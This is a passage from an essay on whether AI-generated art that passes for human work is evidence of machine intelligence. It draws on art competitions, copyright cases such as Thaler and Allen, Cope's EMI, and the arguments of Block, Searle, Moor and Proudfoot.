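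Some complaints are about quality. An AI-generated poster beat 37 other designs to win $1,000 at the Ohio State Fair in 2026, and broke no rule. Axios' *Why the Ohio State Fair AI poster struck a nerve* (2026) reports that Reddit users called it "AI slop" and pointed out that the racing pigs wore the wrong numbers and that the poster included the Liberty Bell, which is in Philadelphia. Wriston likewise thought the ram image so bad that he could not understand how it had beaten any photograph. These prizes are evidence of careless judging if the critics are right, but if the judges are right, the pictures were at least better than the other entries.

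A win by an AI picture is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems, because reporters don't write about the AI entries that lose. Suppose a thousand fairs each received one AI entry among forty, and the judges picked winners at random. About twenty-five AI entries would win first prize, and each could make the local news. To learn anything about the quality of AI pictures from competitions, someone would have to count all the AI entries and compare their win rate with that of the other entries.

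The organisers of a poster contest for a farmers' market in Larimer County, Colorado, found a better way to deal with suspicion. Their only rule was that entrants could not use AI, and when people doubted some of the entries, the organisers asked the artists how they had worked and requested proof. *AI or artist?* (VandenEinde, 2026) reports that one artist produced the carved linoleum block used to print the picture. This process is close to Turing's oral examination, but with a request for proof added. A fluent machine could answer the questions about technique but would have trouble producing the block.

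### Openly AI-made work

Juries and galleries sometimes honour work they know is AI-made. In 2026, the marketing consultant Nóra Bereczki won first place in a contest that the company Reve ran for pictures made with its image generator. HWSW's *Magyar nyertes a generatív képalkotás milliós globális versenyén* (2026) reports that each entrant submitted ten pictures and that three winners shared $175,000. Bereczki's series shows ordinary moments of a Mediterranean holiday, each with one impossible detail, and took her four or five days.

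The jury knew every picture was AI-generated, so the prize is a clear case of recognition, but it went to Bereczki rather than to the AI. She told HWSW that AI is a digital tool for her and not a creative partner, and that art direction and storytelling are still human jobs. According to Euronews' *Van, hogy alkotótársként hivatkoznak az AI-ra, amitől a hideg kiráz* (2026), it gives her the chills when people call AI a co-creator. She has an interest in saying so, just as Reve, whose own creative team did the judging, has an interest in showing what its product can do. The jury still gave pictures marks for not looking AI-generated. Its criteria included natural anatomy and lifelike textures, and entrants had to avoid or repair typical AI faults such as blurred small print.

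In the summer of 2026, the Belfast Exposed gallery showed AI-generated pictures by Johnny Sheridan in an exhibition by Ulster University fine art graduates. May (2026) describes in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* how the decision split artists. In one picture, a green-haired woman in a yellow jumpsuit lies in a foam-lined box labelled "Galatea", after the statue in Greek myth that came to life for its sculptor. Sheridan has said that the pictures deal with misogyny and fears about AI itself, and that making them took far more than pressing a button. The gallery's chief executive defended showing them, as did a photographer who detests generative AI, writing in Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*. The photographer did not much like the pictures, but thought that going back and forth with a program until it renders what you had in mind is a form of creativity,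 which he credited entirely to Sheridan.

Half a year earlier, in the same city, the artists' collective Vault had banned AI-generated work from its Christmas market. The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025) reports that the collective objected to AI because it cannibalises the work of badly paid artists. The two decisions are compatible, because a photography gallery showing graduates' work can ask whether the pictures give visitors something to think about, while a market where artists sell prints to pay the rent has to consider who gets the money. Becker's account predicts this sort of disagreement. It also means that nobody can check the claim that "the art world has accepted AI" without knowing which art world is meant.

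Larger institutions have also shown AI work. The artist and stage designer Es Devlin has put AI-generated images on the walls of London's National Portrait Gallery, according to *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* (May, 2026). *The world's first AI art museum probably isn't what you would expect* (Foley, 2026) describes Dataland, a museum devoted entirely to AI art. The artist Refik Anadol and the Yawanawa, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, brought a joint AI work to the Art Basel Miami Beach fair in December 2026, according to *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol* (Di Liscia, 2026). Hundreds of people protested against an AI exhibition by the digital artist Beeple, but the museum refused to back down, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Több százan tiltakoznak egy AI-művészeti kiállítás ellen* (2026).

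Devlin, Anadol, the Yawanawa and Beeple are the artists in these cases, and they used the software to make their work. Galleries have mostly treated generators the way Dickie proposed to treat Betsy, by calling the work art and crediting the exhibitor. The gallery that billed AICAN as Elgammal's collaborator is one of the few exceptions.

### What buyers and listeners choose

Auctioneers are more willing to name a machine as the artist, because it makes a better story. The art collective Obvious signed *Edmond de Belamy* with a formula from the algorithm, and Christie's sold the portrait for $432,500. Four months later, Sotheby's sold Mario Klingemann's *Memories of Passersby I*, a cabinet containing a computer that endlessly generates new portraits without anyone choosing between them, for £40,000, about an eighth as much. If bidders had been paying for what the machine did by itself, Klingemann's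 work should have sold for more. They seem to have valued *Edmond de Belamy* for being the first AI portrait sold by a major auction house.

In November 2024 Sotheby's sold a portrait of Alan Turing by a humanoid robot called Ai-Da for $1.08 million, against a top estimate of $180,000. A gallery owner, Aidan Meller, had devised the robot, and human assistants had helped to finish the picture. A few months later Christie's held a sale of only AI art, which brought in about $729,000. Thousands of people had signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel the sale, because many of the works came from models that companies had trained on artists' pictures without permission.

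An auction price depends on the two highest bidders, who may love the picture, expect to resell it or enjoy owning a robot's painting. Any of these motives could produce the same price, so a high price is very little evidence of why a wealthy buyer wanted the picture.

Music streaming looks like a better measure, since millions of people take part and they don't need to be rich. Deezer reported in October 2026 that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. The number of streams is closer to a measure of what people want to hear than the number of uploads, which reflects how little the tracks cost to make.

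Stream counts overstate how much people listen to AI-generated music. Deezer found that in 2025 up to 85 per cent of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, which generally means that someone had set up software to play them repeatedly to collect the royalties. If that rate still held, genuine listeners would account for 15 per cent of the AI streams, or between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer.

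But the low share partly reflects how Deezer treats AI tracks, not just what the public thinks of them. Deezer labels them, and experiments show that such labels can lower people's opinion of a work. It also leaves them out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. To measure listeners' own preferences, Deezer would have to recommend unlabelled AI tracks to a random group of subscribers and count how often they skipped them.

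### Who may own a machine's picture

In November 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the US copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its author (The Fashion Law, *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*). The Copyright Office refused, and two courts upheld its decision. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That leaves the appeals court's decision standing but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

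The appeals court based its ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on provisions of the Copyright Act that make sense only if authors are human. A copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus seventy years. When an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Anyone applying to register a work must state the author's nationality or place of residence. A computer program can't own property or have a surviving spouse. Thaler objected that the law has long accepted companies as authors, although they don't have spouses either. But in those cases the law treats the company as the author of something its employees made, so a person still created the work.

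The judges did not find that the Creativity Machine was unintelligent. They said that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry and yet have intelligence comparable to a human's, and they left such cases for Congress to address when they arise.

Thaler's case established that a machine cannot be the author, but left open how much a person must contribute to own the copyright in a picture made with a machine's help. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, concludes that people can own the copyright in what they contribute themselves, such as their own drawing or their arrangement of generated images. It also concludes that, with the technology of the time, prompts alone did not give people enough control over the result. As an example, officials asked a generator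 for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, or mention the human hand that held the newspaper in the resulting image.

Allen is now testing that answer in court. He applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* about three weeks after it won in Colorado. He didn't mention AI, but an official noticed because the prize had been in the news. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen then told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and that Midjourney had offered four pictures each time. He said he selected one, asked for variations, accepted one of those, then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused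 and sued in 2024.

According to the law firm FKKS, Allen argues that the Copyright Office applies a double standard. He says photographers own their pictures even when chance plays a part in them, and nobody asks whether they controlled every detail. The Office compares him to a collector who commissions a painting. The painter is the author even if the collector gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

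The comparison with a commissioned painting is good but limited. Midjourney made four pictures for each of 624 prompts, or 2,496 in all. Choosing one of them is equivalent to answering a little over eleven yes-or-no questions, only about four more than Ines answered by choosing from two hundred. Allen also revised his prompts as he went along, but the Office says there is no sign that the first 623 influenced how Midjourney handled the last. A photographer who takes 2,496 pictures of a street and keeps one has also made a selection, but she chose where to stand for each. The comparison is weaker on authorship, because a commissioned painting has an author, the painter, whereas the Office has ruled out both Allen and Midjourney, so in its view most of the picture has no author.

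The court had not ruled by 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office has drawn a clear line on how much a person must contribute. The question also matters outside competitions. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a popular stick-like internet character that its creator made with seven prompts.

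A win for the Office might not settle much for long because, as the Office points out, Allen's case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Reve's editor lets Bereczki separate a picture into objects and move them around. As people gain this kind of control, they will have a better claim to own the results, even though the machines are more capable than the one Allen used. Copyright in these cases depends on what the person did, so it does not show how intelligent the program is.

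The other cases that the Office cites support the same point. US courts have held that a wildflower garden could not be copyrighted because it owed its form to nature, that a monkey could not sue for copyright infringement, and that copyright law does not protect the creations of divine beings unless a human also contributed. The garden, the monkey and the divine beings differ widely in intelligence, but the law treats them alike because none of them is human. An American court would therefore refuse to recognise a machine as an author, however intelligent it was.

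Allen's lawyers tried to use the prize as evidence, pointing out that the work had "literally won a state art competition". The Office replied that it had never called the picture uncreative and that it does not consider artistic merit when deciding whether to register a work. British law shows how little authorship depends on the machine. In 1988 Parliament decided that when a computer-generated work has no human author, the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it counts as the author. So Ines would probably be the author of the ferry picture in London, while in Washington most of the same picture, made with the same generator, would have no author.

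## Does passing for human art count as evidence of intelligence?

A British court could name Ines as the author of the ferry picture without asking whether her generator is intelligent. People who do want to know often argue from the picture itself. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) describes the idea: if an AI's work fools human observers, we have reason to believe that the AI is creative. It traces this suggestion to work that Pease published in 2011, though the paper by Pease and Colton from that year argues against using such tests. Applied to intelligence, the argument goes like this:

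1. The work passes for human work in a blind test.
2. Making a work that passes takes intelligence.
3. The machine made the work.
4. So the machine is intelligent.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is often true of current generators, at least when a person has selected the picture. But the verdict depends on who is judging as well as on the work, as Noll's Mondrian experiment showed.

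The second premise seems obvious when the maker is a person, because someone painting a convincing harbour has to judge distances, plan the order of the layers and notice when the water looks wrong. Noll's program placed its bars at random and did none of this, and the intelligence behind its picture was his. The premise is still true if it means only that somebody involved was intelligent, but that could be the programmer, the user or a dead painter whose work the program learned from. It then no longer supports the conclusion that the machine is intelligent.

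The third premise is partly true of image generators. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* divides traditional picture-making into vision, planning and execution. A person who types a request supplies much of the vision and none of the execution. Planning is the interesting part because it includes decisions about composition, which show a painter's intelligence. Someone using a generator can get a well-composed picture without knowing anything about composition, so either the machine handled the composition or it took the composition from pictures by people who did know.

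So the argument does not prove its conclusion, though it might still support it. Similarly, a good essay is some evidence that a pupil is clever, even though she may have copied it.

### David Cope's music program

The composer David Cope wrote the program that Boden called Emmy because he could no longer compose. In 1980 he accepted a commission for an opera, spent the fee, and found that C sharp sounded no more interesting to him than C natural, as he recalled in Radiolab's *Musical DNA* (2010). A programmer he met at a party told him that no programs were intelligent, but that he only needed a foil. Cope spent years building one and named it Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. The program turns each note of a composer's music into five numbers, including its pitch and duration, and searches for recurring patterns.

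In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter reduces the method to two steps, chopping up the composer's pieces and reassembling them. Two rules keep the result coherent. Each voice must move from note to note much as voices do in the originals, and each fragment must appear at a point in the new piece similar to where it appeared in the old one. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw, in which each piece has to fit its neighbours and make sense in the whole picture.

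At the University of Oregon in October 1997, the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI, and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. Johnson (1997) reports in *Music by the numbers* that the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. Larson found it very disconcerting that a program could dupe people. One piece from each composer is too small a sample to estimate reliably how often EMI would win, but Larson's loss shows that an intelligent maker can fail a blind test.

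Hofstadter presided over the contest. In a book published in 1979, he had written that a program able to compose such music would have to wander the world and know joy and loneliness. In 1995, he found an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin and played it on his piano. It seemed slightly nostalgic and not at all empty, and it shook him. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, Hofstadter writes that he might not have believed Chopin wrote it, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin did. But when he lectured at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers took an EMI mazurka for Chopin's and a real one for the computer's. His audiences usually did better with short pieces in the style of Bach, and about two thirds of listeners picked out the genuine one.

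In his gloomier moods, Hofstadter thought that EMI might force one of three conclusions on him:

- Chopin was shallower than he had thought.
- Music was shallower than he had thought.
- The human mind was shallower than he had thought.

Hofstadter did not conclude that EMI was intelligent. He knew roughly how it worked, and wrote that he would have paid little attention if he had read about the design without hearing the music. Instead, he reconsidered how much intelligence the music required. Cope agreed about the program, telling Radiolab that there was "nothing intelligent about it" and that he could do everything it did himself if he had ten years.

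Hofstadter's three conclusions do not follow either. EMI assembled its mazurka from patterns in Chopin's own mazurkas, so the nostalgia may have come from Chopin. Hofstadter took some comfort in EMI's lack of a style of its own. Its imitations were also uneven. In 1997 he said that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach, but that twenty or thirty made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. Linda Burman-Hall, who had played the solo part in an EMI piano concerto, told Johnson that the program did well with restrained composers such as Mozart and badly with Bach's son Carl Philipp Emanuel, whose music seems to digress and then turn back. All of this is consistent with a more modest conclusion, that the features that make a short piece sound like Chopin are easier to copy than Hofstadter had supposed.

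### How much a pass should change our minds

EMI shows that a machine can pass without being intelligent. Whether a pass is still evidence depends on how often that happens, which the likelihood ratio makes precise. Divide the chance that a capable machine would pass by the chance that an incapable one would. Multiplying the odds that the machine is capable by this number gives the new odds:

odds after the pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

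Suppose "capable" means having the general ability to plan, judge and adapt that we would credit to a human artist, and that we start with a 50 per cent probability that the AI is capable. The table shows the calculation for an easy test and a hard one. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable system passes | 90% | 90% |
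| Chance that an incapable system passes | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.125 | 9 |
| Probability of capability after a pass | 53% | 90% |
| Probability of capability after a failure | 33% | 10% |

The capable system does equally well in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the incapable one. A newspaper that reports only that a machine passed omits the more important number, which is how often an incapable system would pass.

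That number depends heavily on how easily a program can imitate the style. Random bars are enough to imitate one Mondrian, and untrained children came close to passing for free jazz musicians, but a comic strip whose joke depends on the last panel would be much harder to produce by luck or rearrangement. The number also depends on the judges. Porter and Machery's readers rarely read poetry and could not identify ChatGPT's verses, though Davis found a simple rule that sorted most of them. Expert judges help, but EMI still fooled the expert teachers at Eastman.

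Letting judges make requests makes the biggest difference. Without requests, an incapable system needs only one good picture, which a person may have selected for it. On the hard test, an incapable system with a 10 per cent chance of success per picture has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. If someone always finds a successful picture and shows only that one, a pass raises the probability that the system is capable from 50 per cent to just 53 per cent, the same as on the easy test.

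Ten passes on the easy test would raise the probability from 50 to about 76 per cent if each were independent of the others. They usually aren't, because a trick that works for one picture of a foggy harbour will probably work for another, so ten passes in different styles would be better evidence than ten passes with foggy harbours.

EMI is also a reason to revise these estimates. In 1979 Hofstadter would have put the chance that a program without feelings could write a moving mazurka at close to zero. After EMI wrote one, that chance was higher, so the next program to do so deserved less credit.

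### Block's memorised conversation

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no behaviour can guarantee intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply for every point in every possible hour-long conversation. The machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the next reply. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

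Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own and not her parents'. But he argues that we also need to know how a system produces its behaviour. For example, a man who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time can appear brilliant just by copying each one's moves against the other. EMI's mazurka was a less direct copy, but much of it may still have come from Chopin.

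Some philosophers reject Block's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that such a machine at least processes information, so it may not be obvious that it has no intelligence at all. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that something about the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, Block has not found two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence.

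Others reply that nobody could build Block's machine. The encyclopedia cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a table covering just fifty exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, therefore accepts that the machine is possible in principle but argues that a real machine that passed could not have memorised its answers. Asking enough questions also makes it very unlikely that a machine passes by luck. Suppose a judge draws requests at random from all possible requests, and a machine can satisfy at most half of them. By Shieber's formula, the chance that it satisfies over three quarters of a sample of *k* requests is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 requests, this is about 1 in 500.

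This defence works for conversation but fails for most art tests. A machine that only has to show a picture needs one stored painting, not a table larger than the universe, so Block's toaster can be an ordinary device such as a photocopier. The defence is stronger if the judge may specify the picture. With twenty options for each of ten features, such as the subject, the weather and the direction of the light, a memorising machine would need about ten trillion pictures, and a few more features would make the number too large to store. This is the best reason to prefer tests in which the judge makes requests, such as Riedl's, to exhibitions of anonymous pictures.

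Ruling out memorisation does not establish intelligence. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument might succeed. A generator that recombines what it has learned is far more compact than a lookup table and far more flexible than EMI, but people disagree about whether this process is rich enough to count as intelligent.

### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives an argument that would apply to any program, however compact. In his thought experiment, known as the Chinese Room, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers so good that the people outside assume he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does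 nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Cope's remark that he could do EMI's work by hand in ten years fits this story well. If he gave the job to an accountant who had never heard a mazurka, she might, after years of arithmetic, produce a piece that sounded homesick for Poland without knowing that she was writing music.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this begs the question, because memorising the rules might create an understanding that the man cannot access, much as a single nerve cell has no access to its owner's thoughts. Shieber calls the claim that nothing which merely manipulates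 symbols could be intelligent an article of faith. Block does not accept Searle's argument either.

Someone who is certain that Searle is right will not change her mind when a machine's picture passes for human art. She starts with a probability of zero that the machine understands anything, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who finds his argument plausible could be persuaded a little. Searle's argument is about understanding, and it does not show that a machine lacks ability, because the room in his thought experiment does produce good Chinese answers, just as the accountant produces a good mazurka.

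### Moor's defence

Block's and Searle's objections are strongest against the claim that passing a test guarantees intelligence or is simply what "intelligent" means. The philosopher James Moor never claimed either. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, defends the test as inductive, so a pass is evidence that later discoveries can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a machine that turns out to have passed because a hidden person was operating it by remote control. That discovery should change our minds, but it does not mean that the pass was worthless as evidence beforehand. The same applies to a picture that turns out to be a stored photograph.

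Douglas Stalker objected that a machine's pass is better explained by the particular program it follows. Moor answered, as Shieber recounts, that intelligence explains the pass at least as well. The two explanations may be compatible, just as a pianist's fingers move both because of signals in her nerves and because she knows the piece. But the details of a program can undermine the claim that it is intelligent. The claim is undermined if we learn that the program looked up the answer, and to some extent if it shuffled bits of Chopin. Learning only that it ran a neural network doesn't undermine the claim, because that description fits both clever and stupid programs. The strength of Stalker's objection therefore depends on what we know about the particular program.

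Moor's defence seems right, though it makes the test less exciting. The encyclopedia adds that long sessions with skilled judges provide much stronger evidence than one short session with beginners. A typical art test would do badly by this standard, since untrained people look at a few pictures for a few seconds each and ask no questions.

### When people refuse to be impressed

Block worried that mindless machines might fool people too easily, but also that people might be chauvinists who reject an intelligent machine because its way of thinking seems mechanical. Refusing to recognise a machine as an artist therefore needs the same kind of test as passing, which is to ask how much more likely the refusal is if the machine is incapable than if it is capable.

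If people would refuse recognition to 95 per cent of machines, whether capable or not, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would be exactly 1, and even odds would stay even. The US copyright rule is an extreme case because it denies authorship to every machine. The label experiments are a milder case. Raj's readers marked stories down just as much after reading about how impressive AI was, so their low marks probably would not have followed the machine's abilities very closely.

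Now suppose people are only fairly stubborn, and refuse recognition to 95 per cent of incapable machines and 90 per cent of capable ones. A refusal lowers the probability that a machine is capable from 50 to about 49 per cent, but recognition raises it to 67. When people refuse nearly every machine, a rare recognition is stronger evidence than a refusal. However, the recognition has to result from what the machine can do. AICAN's gallery show was partly due to its publicity, which an incapable program could also have had.

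People also refuse to recognize AI art for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as the Belfast Christmas market did on behalf of badly paid artists.

### Do the standards keep rising?

Supporters of AI often complain that people change the test whenever a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike. Chess counted as a sign of thinking until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and counted for much less afterward. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that calculating machines had similarly helped push arithmetic out of intelligence tests earlier. Turing gave his imaginary witness a sum to do, but no judge today would be impressed by a machine that got it right.

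Experiments suggest that the complaint is partly fair. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers had about 800 people read an article either about the AI revolution or about trees. Those who read about AI then rated traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality, as more essential to being human. *Moving the Goal Posts* found a similar shift in art. People who had first judged an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI when they then judged a human-made one. They applied these criteria to human work too, so the shift was not simply unfair to machines, but it does show that what machines do can change what people look for in art.

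*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares the habit to a "god of the gaps", a god that believers invoke only for what science has not yet explained, and whose role therefore shrinks as science advances. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that the evidence for human-level intelligence is already clear. They call theories that always predict failure just beyond the latest success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. That is true, but Moor could say the same of every test, and evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it.

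Raising the standard is sometimes the right response. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes the more charitable view, that people revise the tests because they now understand intelligence better. Suppose a school sets an exam to test understanding of algebra, then discovers that pupils can pass by memorising last year's answers. The school should change the exam, even if the pupils complain that they met the standard. Similarly, EMI showed how a program could pass a test of musical imitation without whatever people had assumed a composer needs.

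Changing the standard after a machine meets it is unjustified if the machine's success is the only reason to distrust the test. Anyone who proposes a new standard should be able to explain how something unintelligent could have met the old one, and should be willing to apply the new one to people. For example, a rule that real art must express the artist's own suffering would also exclude many cheerful Dutch still lifes.

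If a machine's failure to write a decent sonnet would have counted against its intelligence, its success must count at least slightly in favour, though the two need not count equally. On the easy test in the table, failing lowers the probability from 50 to 33 per cent and passing raises it only to 53. So a sceptic who made much of the early programs' bad poems may reasonably give little, though not zero, weight to a good one now, provided she thinks that even an incapable program would usually manage it.

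Jefferson, at least, had no need to move his standard, since he demanded felt emotion from the start.

### Ability, understanding and feeling

Jefferson's demand and Turing's reply concern different meanings of intelligence, which a comparison from Shieber helps to separate. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because a cold is a hidden cause and its symptoms can appear without it. But nobody can fake fluency in Italian through an hour of unrehearsed conversation, because being fluent means talking like that. Shieber uses the comparison to describe two camps of philosophers, but it also fits two questions about a machine that makes art.

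A machine that can draw whatever people ask for, in the style they choose, and correct the drawing when they complain is good at drawing. It makes no sense to say it is only pretending to be, just as no one can speak a language fluently by pretending.

Art that expresses a feeling is very little evidence that the machine that made it has that feeling. EMI's mazurka sounded nostalgic, but nobody thinks EMI was nostalgic. Current models learn from enormous amounts of work by people who did have feelings, so they would produce sad poems whether or not they felt anything. A convincing sad poem is about equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Better poems will not change this as long as learning from people's poems is enough to explain them.

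Understanding falls somewhere between the two. An examiner can test for it if it means being able to explain a picture, spot what is wrong with it and predict how people will react, but no test of behaviour can detect it if it means whatever the man in Searle's room lacks. *Creativity Reconsidered* similarly recommends defining creativity in a way that can include AI without attributing consciousness to it.

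### What art adds after mathematics

Mathematics now provides stronger evidence of AI ability than art does. In 2026, AI models solved famous open problems, some of which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An incapable system has almost no chance of doing that. The models could not have copied the answers, because nobody had found them. Mathematicians or a computer program can also check a proof line by line, so its correctness doesn't depend on readers' taste.

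Chen, Belkin and colleagues rank the evidence for general intelligence in three tiers. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle as expert performance, including competent creative reasoning, and the highest as revolutionary scientific breakthroughs that few people achieve. Passing for human art in a blind test belongs near the bottom, or in the middle if the judges are demanding. The mathematical results are at least candidates for the top tier.

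If such results have already made someone 99 per cent sure that a model is capable, a pass on the easy art test would raise this to about 99.1 per cent. Another picture that people take for a painting therefore adds very little to the evidence of that model's general ability.

Art is not redundant as evidence, for two reasons. The first is that evidence about one system does not transfer to another. Ines's generator has never proved a theorem, and a language model's success in number theory doesn't show whether the generator planned the ferry or produced it by chance. The generator has to be judged on its own pictures, preferably ones that a stranger requested.

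The second is that proofs reveal little about some abilities. A brilliant mathematician can have no idea why a joke falls flat or why a portrait looks smug. Suppose a model could draw the same ferry twice, so that one picture made people want to board it and the other made them glad to stay ashore. That would show that the model can predict how people feel about a picture. An experimenter could check this by hanging both pictures in the library without captions and asking visitors which ferry they would rather take.

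## Is being creative or intelligent partly a matter of being recognised as such?

Moor and Block disagree about how much passing a test proves about a machine, but both assume that the machine was intelligent or not before anyone judged it. A judge can be right or wrong about its intelligence but does not make it intelligent. Some philosophers and computer scientists think instead that a thing is intelligent, or creative, partly because suitable people respond to it that way, much as a joke is funny partly because it makes people laugh. If they are right, recognising a machine as creative could help to make it creative.

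### Turing's 1948 remark

The idea goes back to "Intelligent Machinery", the 1948 report in which Turing sketched a chess version of his test. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. So one person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

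Turing then described an experiment and said he had actually tried a rougher form of it. A person in one room acts as a "paper machine", using pencil and paper to follow written rules for playing chess. A rather poor chess player in another room plays against either the paper machine or another rather poor player, and tries to tell which. Turing said the player might find this quite difficult.

Taken literally, the remark is only about what people *regard* as intelligent. Training also affects which mushrooms people regard as poisonous, without affecting which ones are. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Turing was making the stronger claim that our response is part of the concept of intelligence. Her best evidence is the design of the imitation game. If Turing had thought intelligence was just a matter of behaviour, he could have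 set the machine a series of tasks. Instead he hid it, added a human rival, and counted how often the interrogator was wrong, so the experiment measures the interrogator's response.

Other scholars read the word "emotional" as a warning against prejudice. Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that Turing called prejudiced objections "purely emotional", which is a separate use of the word, and that nothing else in the section is about bias. This is fair, but her own reading also has to add something to the text, since Turing did not write that we *rightly* regard a thing as intelligent in these circumstances. It is uncertain whether he held this view, but it is worth considering either way.

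### The comparison with colour

Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if a thing has it partly because suitable observers respond to it in a certain way. Colour is the usual example. On a simple version, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Some opinions about a response-dependent property are still better than others. A tomato that looks black under a blue lamp is still red, because the lighting is not normal, and a colour-blind person can be wrong about the tomato's colour.

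In Proudfoot's version for machines, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator, in the actual world, in an imitation game with no restriction on topics. "Average" excludes experts on machines, as Turing did. "In the actual world" rules out Block's machine with memorised conversations, which nobody could build. Proudfoot makes the condition sufficient but not necessary because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might lose the game.

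GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled interrogators 73 per cent of the time in five-minute games. Jones and Bergen did not run the man-woman game that supplies Turing's standard, but the model would fall short of that standard only if a man fooled interrogators more often than it did. Unless five minutes is too short a game, Proudfoot's criterion therefore implies that the model was intelligent, whatever anyone later learned about how it works.

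### Wheeler's two models

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but distinguishes two ways a property can depend on our responses. On what he calls the *transparency model*, to have the property is just to produce the response. This is the usual account of red. On the *reference-fixing model*, the response only picks out which things we are talking about, and their underlying nature determines what it takes to have the property. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but what makes something water is that it is H2O. A sample of H2O that did not look or taste like water would still be water, and fool's gold is not gold even when people mistake it for gold.

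Wheeler thinks that Proudfoot's account commits her to the transparency model and that the reference-fixing model serves Turing better. One reason is that Turing plainly thought an engineer who understands a machine, and therefore denies that it thinks, can be mistaken. On the transparency model, the engineer's only mistake is to disagree with the average interrogator, who is a novice, whereas on the reference-fixing model he is wrong about what sort of inner organisation intelligence requires.

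His other reason is the risk of circularity. The sensation of red is not red, so one can use it to explain what red is. But judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so explaining intelligence in terms of such judgements may tell us very little. Wheeler claims only that the reference-fixing model avoids this problem, not that the problem is fatal.

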